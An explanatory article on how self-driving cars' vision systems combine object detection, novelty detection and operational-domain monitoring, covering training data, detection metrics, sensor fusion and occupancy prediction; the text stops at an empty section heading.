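# Object Detection, Novelty Detection and Operational Domain Detection in the Vision Systems of Self-Driving Cars

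## Why a vision system needs three parts

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, usually together with radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Software turns the camera images into a list of the things on and around the road. Most of this software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The network that produces the list is called an object detector. It draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. This score is not by itself the probability that the prediction is right.

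An object detector returns an answer for any image, including images of things absent from its training data and images taken in weather its makers never meant the car to drive in. Engineers therefore add two components. A novelty detector flags inputs unlike the training data, which the research literature mostly calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An operational domain detector decides whether the car is within the conditions its makers designed it for, or about to leave them. These two components do different jobs, although some writers treat them as one. Some images should trigger only one of them, and some of the object detector's worst mistakes should trigger neither.

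### From a camera image to the brakes

Suppose a driverless shuttle with no driver's seat carries passengers around a city centre. Its makers designed it for mapped streets in daylight, without heavy rain or fog. A man steps off the kerb twenty metres ahead. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a four-stage model for what happens next: sense, understand, decide, act.

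The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values each, one image contains about six million numbers. The object detector turns those numbers into a few boxes, including one around the man with the class "pedestrian" and a score of, say, 0.93. Further software discards the boxes with low scores, locates the remaining objects in the street, and compares their boxes with those from the previous image to detect what is moving. A planner then extrapolates the man's path, computes that it will cross the shuttle's in about two seconds, and selects braking. Low-level controllers set the brake pressure.

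In this design, the planner receives the object detector's boxes but not the image. If the detector returns no box for the man, the planner treats the street as clear and the shuttle drives on, unless radar or lidar detects him. The list of boxes doesn't show that one is missing, because the detector can return the same list for an empty street as for a street with a pedestrian it missed.

### The operating domain and the levels of automation

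Engineers call the shuttle's restriction to daylight, dry weather and mapped streets its operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain for short. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering society SAE International, defines the term as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can concern the environment, geography, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. SAE gives a similar example of a vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

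A driving feature has a single operating domain, however many variables define it, and it works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. The shuttle therefore needs a mapped street, daylight, and no heavy rain or fog, and it is outside its domain if any of these conditions fails. SAE does allow for brief disturbances, so a short stretch of worn lane markings need not count as an exit if the system can bridge it by other means. SAE also notes that manufacturers may set the limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, rather than by technical ability. The shuttle's makers might exclude night service because few people would pay for it, in which case the edge of the domain would be a poor guide to where the object detector begins to fail.

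SAE sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5, by who does which part of the driving. Only levels 2 to 5 matter for a vision system like the shuttle's.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road, responds to whatever the system cannot handle, and stays ready to take over at any moment. In effect, the driver does the novelty detection and domain detection.

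At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its domain. A person need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it. The domains have been narrow. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes systems that until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and the EQS.

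A Level 4 system also handles the fallback, the response when it can no longer drive as intended, so everyone on board is a passenger. The shuttle is Level 4, and so are Waymo's cars, the example in Božović (2026), *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

A Level 5 car has no design limits on place, weather or time of day. It must be able to drive wherever an ordinary driver reasonably could, though SAE still expects it to stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

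SAE adds that all Level 3 and Level 4 features are "designed to monitor and enforce their ODD limitations while engaged". A Level 4 shuttle that cannot detect the edge of its domain would therefore not fit the description of Level 4. But J3016 only defines terms, and does not impose requirements or prescribe a method. The international edition of the same text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review.

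### What a test score covers

To make an object detector, people first draw boxes around the objects in many images and name what is in each box. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from these correct labels. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, until the average loss over n images, (1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i), is small, where f is the network, x_i is the i-th image and y_i is its correct labels. Engineers then run the trained network on test images they kept out of training, and report how many objects it found and how many of its boxes were wrong.

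That test average is a good estimate of future performance only if the test images and the future images come from the same source in the same proportions. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. Drawing on their work at the supplier Bosch, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* why it fails on open roads. Developers never have every road scene, only a sample, which they divide into training, validation and test sets. Any figure for how well the network generalises is therefore an approximation, and it can be systematically wrong if the sampling was biased. Suppose the shuttle's makers recorded all their images on weekday mornings. Neither the training set nor the test set would include scenes from other times, so the test score could not show how well the network handles them.

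The world also changes after the training data is recorded. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets do not contain. A detector trained on such data would generally class a scooter rider as a pedestrian, which is dangerous if the planner then predicts that the rider will move at walking pace for the next two seconds.

Average performance is also a weak measure of safety, because standard loss functions count every example equally, whereas safety engineers weigh an event by its severity as well as its frequency. A network can perform very well on average and still fail on a rare object where a mistake would do great harm. Collecting more data helps, but Abrecht and colleagues argue that it can never fully close the gap between the dataset and the operating domain, because the dataset is finite and the domain varies almost without limit.

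### Three sets of inputs that do not coincide

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) offers a clear way to think about all the images that the shuttle's camera could produce. Some fall inside the operating domain. Some belong to the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs that the training data represents. For some, the object detector's output is correct, and the paper calls these the model scope.

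People describe the operating domain in words, by its weather, light and roads. The training distribution is a distribution of pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues stress that a distribution of sensor data is a different kind of thing from a domain that humans describe by its meaning. Nobody can write down the model scope, because that would require the right answer for every possible image. The scope is also specific to one network, so retraining the shuttle's detector changes its scope but not the operating domain.

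Hodge and colleagues show how the sets differ using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. Similarity to the training data is a matter of degree, and this sign is near the edge of what the data covers. The network may also fail to learn a third sign despite having enough images of it, because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, at the expense of performance on that sign. Each case has a different remedy: keeping the car in Europe for the first, collecting more images for the second, and changing the training for the third.

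The shuttle can meet the same three mismatches in the course of a week.

When dense fog rolls in, the shuttle is outside its operating domain. The domain detector should catch this, with help from a visibility sensor or a weather service if the camera alone is not enough. A novelty detector may well raise an alarm too if the training images contain no fog, but training sets often include images from outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images of airport runways against the flight limits in their own domain, only about 64 per cent complied. If the shuttle's makers added foggy images from another project to their dataset, fog is not novel, so the novelty detector should not raise an alarm.

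On a bright, dry morning, a lorry's trailer lies on its side across a mapped street. The scene meets every condition of the operating domain, so the domain detector correctly reports nothing. The training images may show thousands of trailers, but none with its axles and underside facing the camera. The object detector might therefore draw no box, or draw one with a useless class, so the system needs the novelty detector to flag the trailer.

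The hardest case is a missed detection of a familiar object in ordinary conditions. Suppose a woman in a grey coat crosses the street on a clear afternoon, and the object detector returns no box for her. The training data contain many people like her. The domain detector and the novelty detector raise no alarm, and both are working correctly, so improving either one would not help her. A more accurate object detector, a second sensor or an error monitor could help. An error monitor predicts whether the object detector's current output is wrong, whether or not the input is novel. Dario and colleagues call such failures in-distribution errors and acknowledge that engineers can rarely establish their cause. One known source is adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to mislead the network.

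The sets also come apart in harmless ways, which matter because they produce needless alarms.

| What the camera records | Inside the operating domain? | Like the training data? | Processed correctly? | Part that should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian, missed | Yes | Yes | No | Error monitor, if the shuttle has one |
| Overturned trailer in daylight | Yes | No | Probably not | Novelty detector |
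| Bus in an unfamiliar colour scheme | Yes | Not quite | Yes | None, though the novelty detector may raise an alarm |
| Dense fog | No | Depends on the dataset | Unreliably | Domain detector |
| Well-lit street on a clear night | No | Depends on the dataset | Often | Domain detector |

Stopping for the oddly coloured bus delays the passengers without making them safer. On the clear night, however, the shuttle should not be out, because the makers have not shown that the object detector does well in those conditions, although it may.

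Dario and colleagues instead draw both the training distribution and the model scope inside the operating domain. They place the training distribution there because developers ought to collect data to represent a domain they have already specified, and the model scope there because images from outside the domain should never reach the network. They acknowledge that these are choices, and that in theory the training distribution and the domain need not be related. For the shuttle, this nesting should be checked image by image.

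### Changes of appearance and changes of content

Fog also differs from the trailer in that it changes only how a street looks, while the trailer changes what is in the street. This difference affects how one builds a novelty detector.

Researchers call a change in appearance a covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in p(x), the distribution of images, while p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for image x, stays constant. Their standard example is a network trained on daytime images and then used at night. A man at the kerb is still a pedestrian at night, but his pixels are darker and the contrast around him is lower. A blurred camera or more rain than the designers expected can cause the same kind of shift.

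A semantic shift is a change in content. Dario and colleagues include in this category new classes of object, new attributes of familiar classes, and familiar objects that interact in odd ways. Hodge and colleagues divide the idea more formally into label shift and concept shift. In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels, p(y), change, but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. In a concept shift, the images stay the same but people revise the labels. This would happen if the shuttle's operator decided to give scooter riders their own class instead of labelling them "pedestrians". The formula for label shift fits a new class rather loosely, because a class absent from training has no earlier p(x|y) to compare with.

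Neither kind of shift shows whether the car has left its operating domain. Low winter sun and a smear on the lens both change how the street looks, but the shuttle may still be well inside its domain. Both shifts can also occur together, as in Hodge and colleagues' example of a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route is closed.

Changes in appearance are easier to detect than changes in content. As Dario and colleagues explain, a monitor can measure simple properties of the image, such as brightness or saturation, and compare them with their usual range in the training set. Detecting a change in content requires a method complex enough to interpret what the image shows, because an overturned trailer in sunshine can have normal brightness. Testing a novelty detector only on darkened or artificially fogged images therefore tells a developer almost nothing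 about whether it would detect the trailer.

### The division as an engineering pattern

In the shuttle, the object detector identifies for the planner the road users and obstacles that the vehicle must not hit. The novelty detector warns when the test results give no reason to rely on the object detector's output. The domain detector keeps the shuttle from driving in conditions in which its makers have not claimed it is safe.

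This division is a useful engineering pattern, but the work could be split in other ways. SAE's vocabulary covers monitoring the operating domain but leaves the system's internal design open. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" for the whole field, which includes detecting that the car has left its domain. Their diagram also implies that the balance of work shifts with the level of automation, because at Level 5 the operating domain grows to cover the real world and nearly everything a domain detector would have caught becomes a problem of novelty or ordinary error.

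The reasons for keeping the parts separate are mostly practical. A domain detector can often consist of explicit rules ("no driving when visibility falls below so many metres"), and Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. A novelty detector relies on statistics of the training data, so it has to change when the data change. Developers also respond differently to the two kinds of alarm. After a fog alarm they may have nothing to fix, while after the trailer they have images to collect and label. The separation is also partly historical. According to Dario and colleagues, safety engineers worked on monitoring the domain and machine-learning researchers worked on detecting unfamiliar data, largely independently of each other.

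Dario and colleagues propose a variant that puts three monitors around the object detector, and test it on runway detection for landing aircraft. Before the detector runs, the domain monitor checks the operating conditions, and the novelty monitor then looks for images that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. After the detector runs, the error monitor looks for signs of failure in the detector's internal values or output. Each monitor handles one type of threat. The error monitor covers the missed pedestrian, a case that no part of the simpler scheme covered, although it may not catch the miss.

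Dario and colleagues define a novelty monitor more narrowly than most of the field does, as one that examines only the input and data about it. They class anything that reads the object detector's internal values or output as an error monitor, whatever its designers call it. They argue that an alarm from inside the network is ambiguous, since it could mean a strange image or a poor reading of a normal one. The reasoning is sound, but the definition reclassifies most published out-of-distribution detection methods. It also sorts methods by where they take their signal, while engineers usually choose them by what they want to catch. Hodge and colleagues keep the wider usage, in which a novelty detector may use the network's own features. The name matters in practice because Dario and colleagues require error monitors to be tested against the detector's actual mistakes. If the shuttle's novelty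 detector reads the object detector's internal values, they would want evidence that its alarms coincide with missed pedestrians and wrong boxes, not just a record of spotting unusual images.

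## Building and testing the object detector

The operating domain determines which images the shuttle's makers need. The description "mapped city streets in daylight, without heavy rain or fog" is not detailed enough to plan a recording, so they expand it into a list of what the cameras will capture: pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, buses and delivery vans, at junctions, crossings and tram stops, in low sun, deep shade and light rain. They then decide how many images they want for each entry.

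### From the operating domain to labelled images

Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can specify a scene down to its textures and pixels, so any list of what to record will be incomplete. They suggest using the operating domain to plan the recording, and relying on varied footage from real streets for the details that nobody thought to list. A test track is less likely to supply those details because it contains only what its designers put there.

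Ordinary recordings also contain far fewer wheelchair users than people on foot, because there are fewer of them on the street. The makers can record more of the rare cases, show the network the existing images of them more often, or generate synthetic ones, as Henne, Gansloser and colleagues suggest in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*. But extra data for one group can change the detector's performance on the others, and synthetic images differ from camera images in ways that may lead the network to learn the wrong features.

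People then have to draw the boxes. The public dataset nuScenes, which many of the results below use, illustrates the scale of this work. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes nuScenes as 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. For two moments in each second, annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects in ten classes. The 150 validation scenes alone contain roughly 122,000 objects, about twenty per labelled moment.

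Annotators need written rules for ambiguous cases, such as whether a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, or whether a child gets a box if only her head shows above a parked car. If two annotators decide differently, the network trains on contradictory labels. Wrong labels in the test set can also make the detector look better or worse than it is.

Before training, developers set some images aside for testing. They should not choose them at random, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and a random draw would put one frame of a crossing pedestrian in the training set and the next in the test set. The detector would then score well on people it had already seen. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage and note that it can also happen when both sets come from the same part of a city. In the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, all images from a given city belong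 to the same set, which avoids this problem.

### How a single-stage detector finds a pedestrian

A single-stage detector predicts bounding boxes from an image in one pass through the network, whereas a two-stage detector first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each region. The shuttle's image is 1920 by 1080 pixels, padded with eight blank rows so that it divides evenly.

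The first part of the network, the backbone, is a stack of layers that slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. These records form a grid, which shrinks every few layers. The backbone passes on three grids, with cells that cover squares of 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side respectively. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers called features. The finest grid has 240 by 136 cells and preserves small details and exact positions. The coarsest has 60 by 34 cells, each summarising a much larger part of the street.

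A distant pedestrian is only a few cells high on the fine grid, and those cells alone may look like a post. The next part, the neck, enlarges the coarse grids and merges them with the fine ones, so the features around the pedestrian also contain information about the crossing she is standing on.

For each cell, the head then predicts a score for every class and the four distances from the cell's centre to the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. The three grids have 42,840 cells in total, so the head produces that many candidate boxes for a street that may contain fifteen objects. Nearly all of these boxes have scores close to zero, and the software drops every box below a chosen confidence threshold.

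Several neighbouring cells usually find the same pedestrian, which leaves a cluster of almost identical boxes. The usual way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. In a crowd, this can delete correct boxes. If a child walks half hidden behind her father, their boxes overlap heavily, and the software may delete the child's box as a duplicate of the father's. Some newer detectors are trained to produce one box per object and skip this step.

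For training, the software assigns each labelled box to a few cells near its centre and marks the rest as background. The loss adds up the errors in the class scores and in the box edges. Because background cells outnumber the others by roughly hundreds to one, developers often use a loss that gives less weight to cells the network already gets right. They can also give more weight to more dangerous mistakes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example that classifying a person as road is more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck. They want developers to justify every such choice and test for side effects.

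### Scoring the boxes

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the side. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so the IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or 0.67. This prediction is correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it is wrong and the pedestrian also counts as missed.

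Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which can raise recall but not lower it, and usually lowers precision.

Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off for one class. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, which in descending order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 at the first pedestrian found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which counts as 0. The AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth this calculation. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and often over several matching thresholds too.

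AP measures a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but on the road the shuttle uses only one threshold per class, which someone has to choose.

### Choosing a threshold and testing in new places

The makers choose the threshold using validation images, kept separate from the training and test images. Suppose these show 1,000 pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector returns 900 pedestrian boxes, of which 855 are correct, so precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.86. At 0.2, it returns 1,200 boxes, of which 936 are correct, so precision falls to 0.78 and recall rises to 0.94. The lower threshold finds 81 more people but adds 219 false boxes, some of which would make the shuttle brake unnecessarily and perhaps throw a standing passenger. One compromise is to set a low threshold and have the tracking software wait until a box appears in two of three consecutive frames.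 This removes many false boxes but delays the response to real people by a frame or two.

Ideally, boxes with a score of 0.8 would be right eight times out of ten. Modern networks typically produce scores that are too high, which developers can correct by calibration. The simplest method divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant, fitted on validation data, before turning them into scores. If the detector scores each class separately, this does not change the order of the boxes within a class, so AP stays the same. Henne and colleagues caution that the correction holds only for inputs resembling the data it was fitted on. It is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar images, which concern safety engineers most.

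The detector's final test should use streets that are absent from its training data, even if the shuttle will only drive a fixed set of mapped streets. A detector trained and tested on the same streets can score well by learning their backgrounds, and its score then drops when a shopfront changes or scaffolding goes up. The makers would do best to run two tests, one in a district not used for training and one on footage of the shuttle's own route recorded months after the training data.

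They should also break the results down by distance, light and type of road user, because an overall score can hide poor performance on one group. Each split leaves fewer examples per group, which makes the miss rates less certain. If the detector finds all 300 wheelchair users in a test, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies only to 300 separate encounters, since 300 frames of one person are closer to a single trial.

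### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

The boxes so far are in pixels, while the planner needs positions in metres, and a camera image does not directly measure distance. Lidar measures distance precisely, but its points become sparser with range and its measurements degrade in bad weather. Radar works through fog and rain and measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, but it gives a much coarser picture. Current systems combine data from all three sensors on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above with the car at the centre.

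How data is placed on the grid depends on the sensor. For a camera, the network estimates how far away each part of the image is, places that part's features along the line of sight at the likely distances, and adds them to the ground cells below. Lidar points already include distance, so they need no such estimate. PointPillars, for example, groups them into vertical columns so that an image network can process them. Radar points can be placed on the grid in the same way, along with their speeds. The network then stacks the grids and passes them through shared layers. In the CenterPoint design, the head detects peaks that mark the centres of objects and predicts each object's size and heading.

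Tests suggest that combining sensors helps, though how much depends on the task. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2026) compares one family of detectors on TUMTraf, a dataset recorded at an intersection near Munich. For objects visible from the test car, mAP was 28.6 with the camera alone, 57.0 with lidar alone and 61.9 with both. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas et al., 2026), from the self-driving company Waabi, describes a network that uses camera, lidar and radar. Removing the radar input lowered its mAP for vehicles more than 200 metres ahead from 42.6 to 34.5, while removing the camera barely changed the result. These figures come from Waabi's unreleased recordings and cover only vehicles. A city shuttle has little use for 200 metres of range, and it relies on its camera to detect things much smaller than vehicles.

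A shared grid also needs exact alignment. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, its features for an object 50 metres away end up almost 90 centimetres from the matching lidar points. Combining the sensors in one network also weakens the safety argument. The network has one head and returns one list of detections, so a mistake in the shared layers affects detection from all the sensors at once. Makers who want the radar to catch a pedestrian that the main detector missed have to keep a separate processing path for the radar.

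Benchmarks score these detectors on the ground plane. In nuScenes, a prediction is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, and mAP averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. At the loosest limit, a pedestrian placed in the wrong lane can still count as found. The main score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), takes half its weight from mAP and the rest from how accurately the system measures the objects it finds. The benchmark excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so published scores do not measure how well a system detects people visible only to the camera.

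### Why a good average can hide a dangerous detector

Recall and mAP give equal weight to missing a pedestrian at 80 metres and missing one at 10 metres, although the nearer miss is more dangerous. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), the shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and moderate braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres ahead, it has almost ten seconds and dozens of further chances to find her. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead is only 1.2 seconds away and already inside the stopping distance.

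They also do not reflect the order of the misses. If the camera takes ten images per second and the detector misses a man in ten of a hundred frames, recall is 90 per cent. Tracking software can bridge the gaps if the misses are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the shuttle drives more than eight metres without the man on its list of detected objects. Flicker, where a detector finds an object only sporadically although the video hardly changes, is common enough that Abrecht and colleagues list it as a safety concern.

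Several groups have proposed measures that give dangerous errors more weight. The simplest use distance. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the required accuracy of a box depend on how far away the object is. The metric then checks whether the object is, or soon will be, closer than a safe following distance, and accounts for how long the system took to detect it.

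Others use time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. *EPSM* (2025) combines it with the likely severity of the crash, which depends on the type of object. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such measures treat only objects on a collision course as critical, and that someone still has to choose how many seconds is too few. For example, a woman waiting at the kerb has no time to collision until she steps into the road. Measures based on reachability account for her by calculating where she could be within the next few seconds.

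Liao and colleagues instead use a measure that gives a higher score to a prediction that covers the whole object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it really is. In the earlier example of a pedestrian of 100 by 200 pixels, the box shifted by 20 pixels has an IoU of 0.67 but covers only 80 per cent of her. A box centred on her that is 160 pixels wide has a lower IoU, 0.63, but covers her completely. The shifted box is more dangerous despite its higher IoU, because a planner that keeps clear of it might not keep clear of the pedestrian, while one that keeps clear of the wide box will.

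In earlier simulations by the same group, the absolute correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.81 for the new coverage measure. The average of NDS and the coverage measure reached 0.93. The coverage measure alone was hardly better than NDS, and most of the gain came from combining the two. Simulations by another group would make the result more convincing, since Liao and colleagues designed the coverage measure themselves.

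Liao and colleagues found that roadside sensors, which the shuttle's operator might well consider for a fixed route, helped much less under a related measure. Adding the sensors at the TUMTraf intersection raised the lidar detector's ordinary mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When the group recalculated the overlap so that the side of an object nearest the car counted most, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The detector found more objects with the roadside data, but it also tended to place them slightly too far from the car. When the group used the weighted overlap as a training loss for two camera-based detectors, both improved on the safety-oriented score and on mAP, though only by about a point or less.

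The most direct approach is to run the planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and compare the two paths. An error that leaves the path unchanged is not penalized. But the result applies only to the planner tested, and an update to that planner can make a harmless error harmful.

None of these measures has become standard. Without waiting for a standard, the shuttle's makers can report two things that are easy to compute and interpret correctly: recall calculated separately for pedestrians within 15, 30 and 60 metres, and the longest run of consecutive misses inside the stopping distance.

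### Objects that are not on the class list

All of this assumes that the object belongs to one of the dataset's classes, but the class lists are short. The Waymo Open Dataset labels vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists for detection, and nuScenes has ten classes, as *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) notes.

Suppose a sofa has fallen off a van onto the shuttle's route. The detection head can only score it as one of the known classes. If all the scores are low, the software discards the boxes and the sofa goes undetected. Training makes this more likely, because any unlabelled object in a training image counts as background, and the loss penalises the network for putting a box on it. If the sofa resembles a known class, the detector may instead label it a car with high confidence, and the planner will then treat it as an object that could drive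 off.

Open-world detection tries to find such objects anyway. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) splits the problem into separating objects of any kind from the background and then telling the known objects from the unknown ones. (Many papers use "open-world" only for systems that also learn the new classes later, and call detection without this step "open-set".) Merging all the classes into a single "object" class is not enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* that three-dimensional datasets are too small and label too few kinds of object for a network to learn what objects in general look like.

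Liu and colleagues' own detector gets that knowledge from images. Before training, they run the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines regions in photographs without naming them. They filter out fragments, project the remaining regions into a three-dimensional cloud of points measured in the same scene, and add the resulting boxes to the human labels. They then train the detector on both, without class names. They report gains in average recall of up to 16.0 per cent over other open-world detectors and 13.5 per cent over conventional ones. They present outdoor scenes as an extension of the method, so these gains are weak evidence of how well it would work on streets.

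Another approach, open-vocabulary detection, compares each region with words that the user supplies, so it can find a sofa if the user has entered "sofa". It can still miss an object when given the right word. Sykora and colleagues tested several text-prompted systems on Spotting the Unexpected, a driving dataset with lidar labels for rare objects on real roads. After looking at the scenes, they gave the systems the names of the objects in them, and the highest recall was 59.5 per cent. A method that used only geometry, looking for anything that rises above the road surface, reached 79.9 per cent.

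Scores for unknown objects should be interpreted carefully because test sets rarely label all of them. If a detector correctly boxes an unlabelled bin, the box counts as a false positive. *Beyond Known Objects* addresses this with a relabelled set of everyday photographs that marks more than four times as many unknown objects as the original. For driving, *YOLO-UniOW* (2024) uses a benchmark derived from nuScenes, whose classes are ordinary road objects that annotators had already chosen to label. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) found that formal protocols for testing detectors on unknown objects in three-dimensional data were still underexplored.

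### Marking space as filled

The planner can avoid the sofa without identifying it, as long as it has a map showing that the space is occupied. Occupancy prediction provides this map. The network divides the surroundings into small cubes called voxels and predicts whether each one is occupied. Most versions also predict a class, but the occupied space remains on the map even if the class is wrong. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) argues that occupancy prediction suits irregular hazards, such as overturned vehicles and rubble, which don't fit a bounding box or a fixed list of classes.

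The usual benchmark, Occ3D-nuScenes, divides a space around the car 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high into 640,000 voxels, each 40 centimetres across. It has 17 classes of filled space plus "free", and scores only voxels that the cameras can see. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CGOcc*, predict the grid from six camera images. They represent the scene as 7,200 soft, overlapping blobs, each with a position, a shape and class probabilities, and compute each voxel from the blobs around it. Their IoU is 56.3 per cent for filled against free space, but averages only 31.1 per cent over the classes. On the same validation set, *DualPathOcc* (2026) reports a class average of 37.4 per cent, and 39.7 per cent for a larger variant.

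The scores for individual classes are more informative. Huang and colleagues report 47.8 per cent for cars and 18.8 for pedestrians. Part of this gap comes from how IoU is calculated. If a person is two voxels wide and the prediction is one voxel off, the two overlap in only one column out of three, so the IoU falls to 0.33. The lowest score, 10.5, is for "others", the catch-all class. The figure of 56.3 also overstates how well the method detects obstacles, because the benchmark counts the road surface as filled space, and roads are large and easy to predict.

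Sykora and colleagues therefore have their network predict a second property, whether the filled space would block the car. They train it without human labels. The space between the lidar and the point where its beam hits something must be free, and they count a short stretch behind that point as filled. To separate obstacles from ground, they combine the heights of the lidar points with the surface angles that another network estimates from the camera image. After training on the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, they ran the network on Spotting the Unexpected without adjustment. Its AP for obstacles was 81.6 per cent and its recall 71.3 per cent. That is strong for objects and sensors that were not in the training data, but the test covers only 22 sequences, and the network missed more than a quarter of the labelled obstacle data.

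Occupancy networks that predict from cameras still perform worse in new places. *OccAny* (2026) presents one that runs on unfamiliar datasets and camera arrangements without retraining, but concludes that it remains substantially behind networks trained with labels from the target dataset.

An occupancy network can fail on unknown objects much as a box detector does. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) give an existing network a scene with clothing lying in the street, and the network fills only a few scattered voxels where the clothing is. In other cases, such networks assign the unknown object to a class with very few training examples, like "bicyclist". In SemanticKITTI, another driving dataset, people make up 0.07 per cent of the labelled voxels. The planner may receive an almost empty patch of road, or a cyclist who isn't there, and nothing in the grid marks either as doubtful.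 Zhang and colleagues respond by attaching a novelty score to every voxel, as *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) did earlier.

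## How novelty detectors work

A novelty detector computes a novelty score for each input, which should be low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for those that don't. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that the developers chose using validation data. Methods differ mainly in whether they compute the score from the camera image, the object detector's internal features, or the object detector's output. Methods that use the features or the output can usually work with an already trained object detector, but they cannot recover information that the object detector has discarded.

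### Scores from the image

The methods that need the least computing power check simple image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. The shuttle's makers could flag any image in which one of these falls outside the range covering 99 per cent of the training images. This takes almost no computing power and leaves the object detector unchanged. It can detect a dirty lens or a dark street, but not the overturned trailer.

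Some novelty detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to describe every possible image, so the network mostly learns what the training images have in common. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, usually (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)², where x_i is the i-th of the image's n pixel values and x̂_i is the rebuilt value. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the network on known images only and then treat a new image as novel if its error exceeds the 99th percentile of the training errors. Earlier researchers had used autoencoders in this way to tell night-time driving images from daytime ones.

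Some dangerous scenes don't have unusual pixels the way night-time images do. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two very similar images of a zebra crossing, one where the car must stop and one where it may drive on. They demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on digits can recognise letters as novel, but when they left three of the ten digits out of the training set, it accepted many images of those digits as known. They improved the results by comparing a classifier's responses to the original image and the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of comparing the two pixel by pixel. This version found all the unseen digits, but digits on a plain background are much simpler than street scenes, and Rausch and colleagues left road tests for later work.

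Small objects are also harder to detect, because the error is an average over the whole image. A sofa that measures 100 by 60 pixels covers 0.3 per cent of the shuttle's image, so the average hardly changes even if the autoencoder rebuilds the sofa very badly. An autoencoder also needs its own training and runs as a second network beside the object detector, but its training images need no labels and the object detector does not have to change.

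### Distances between features

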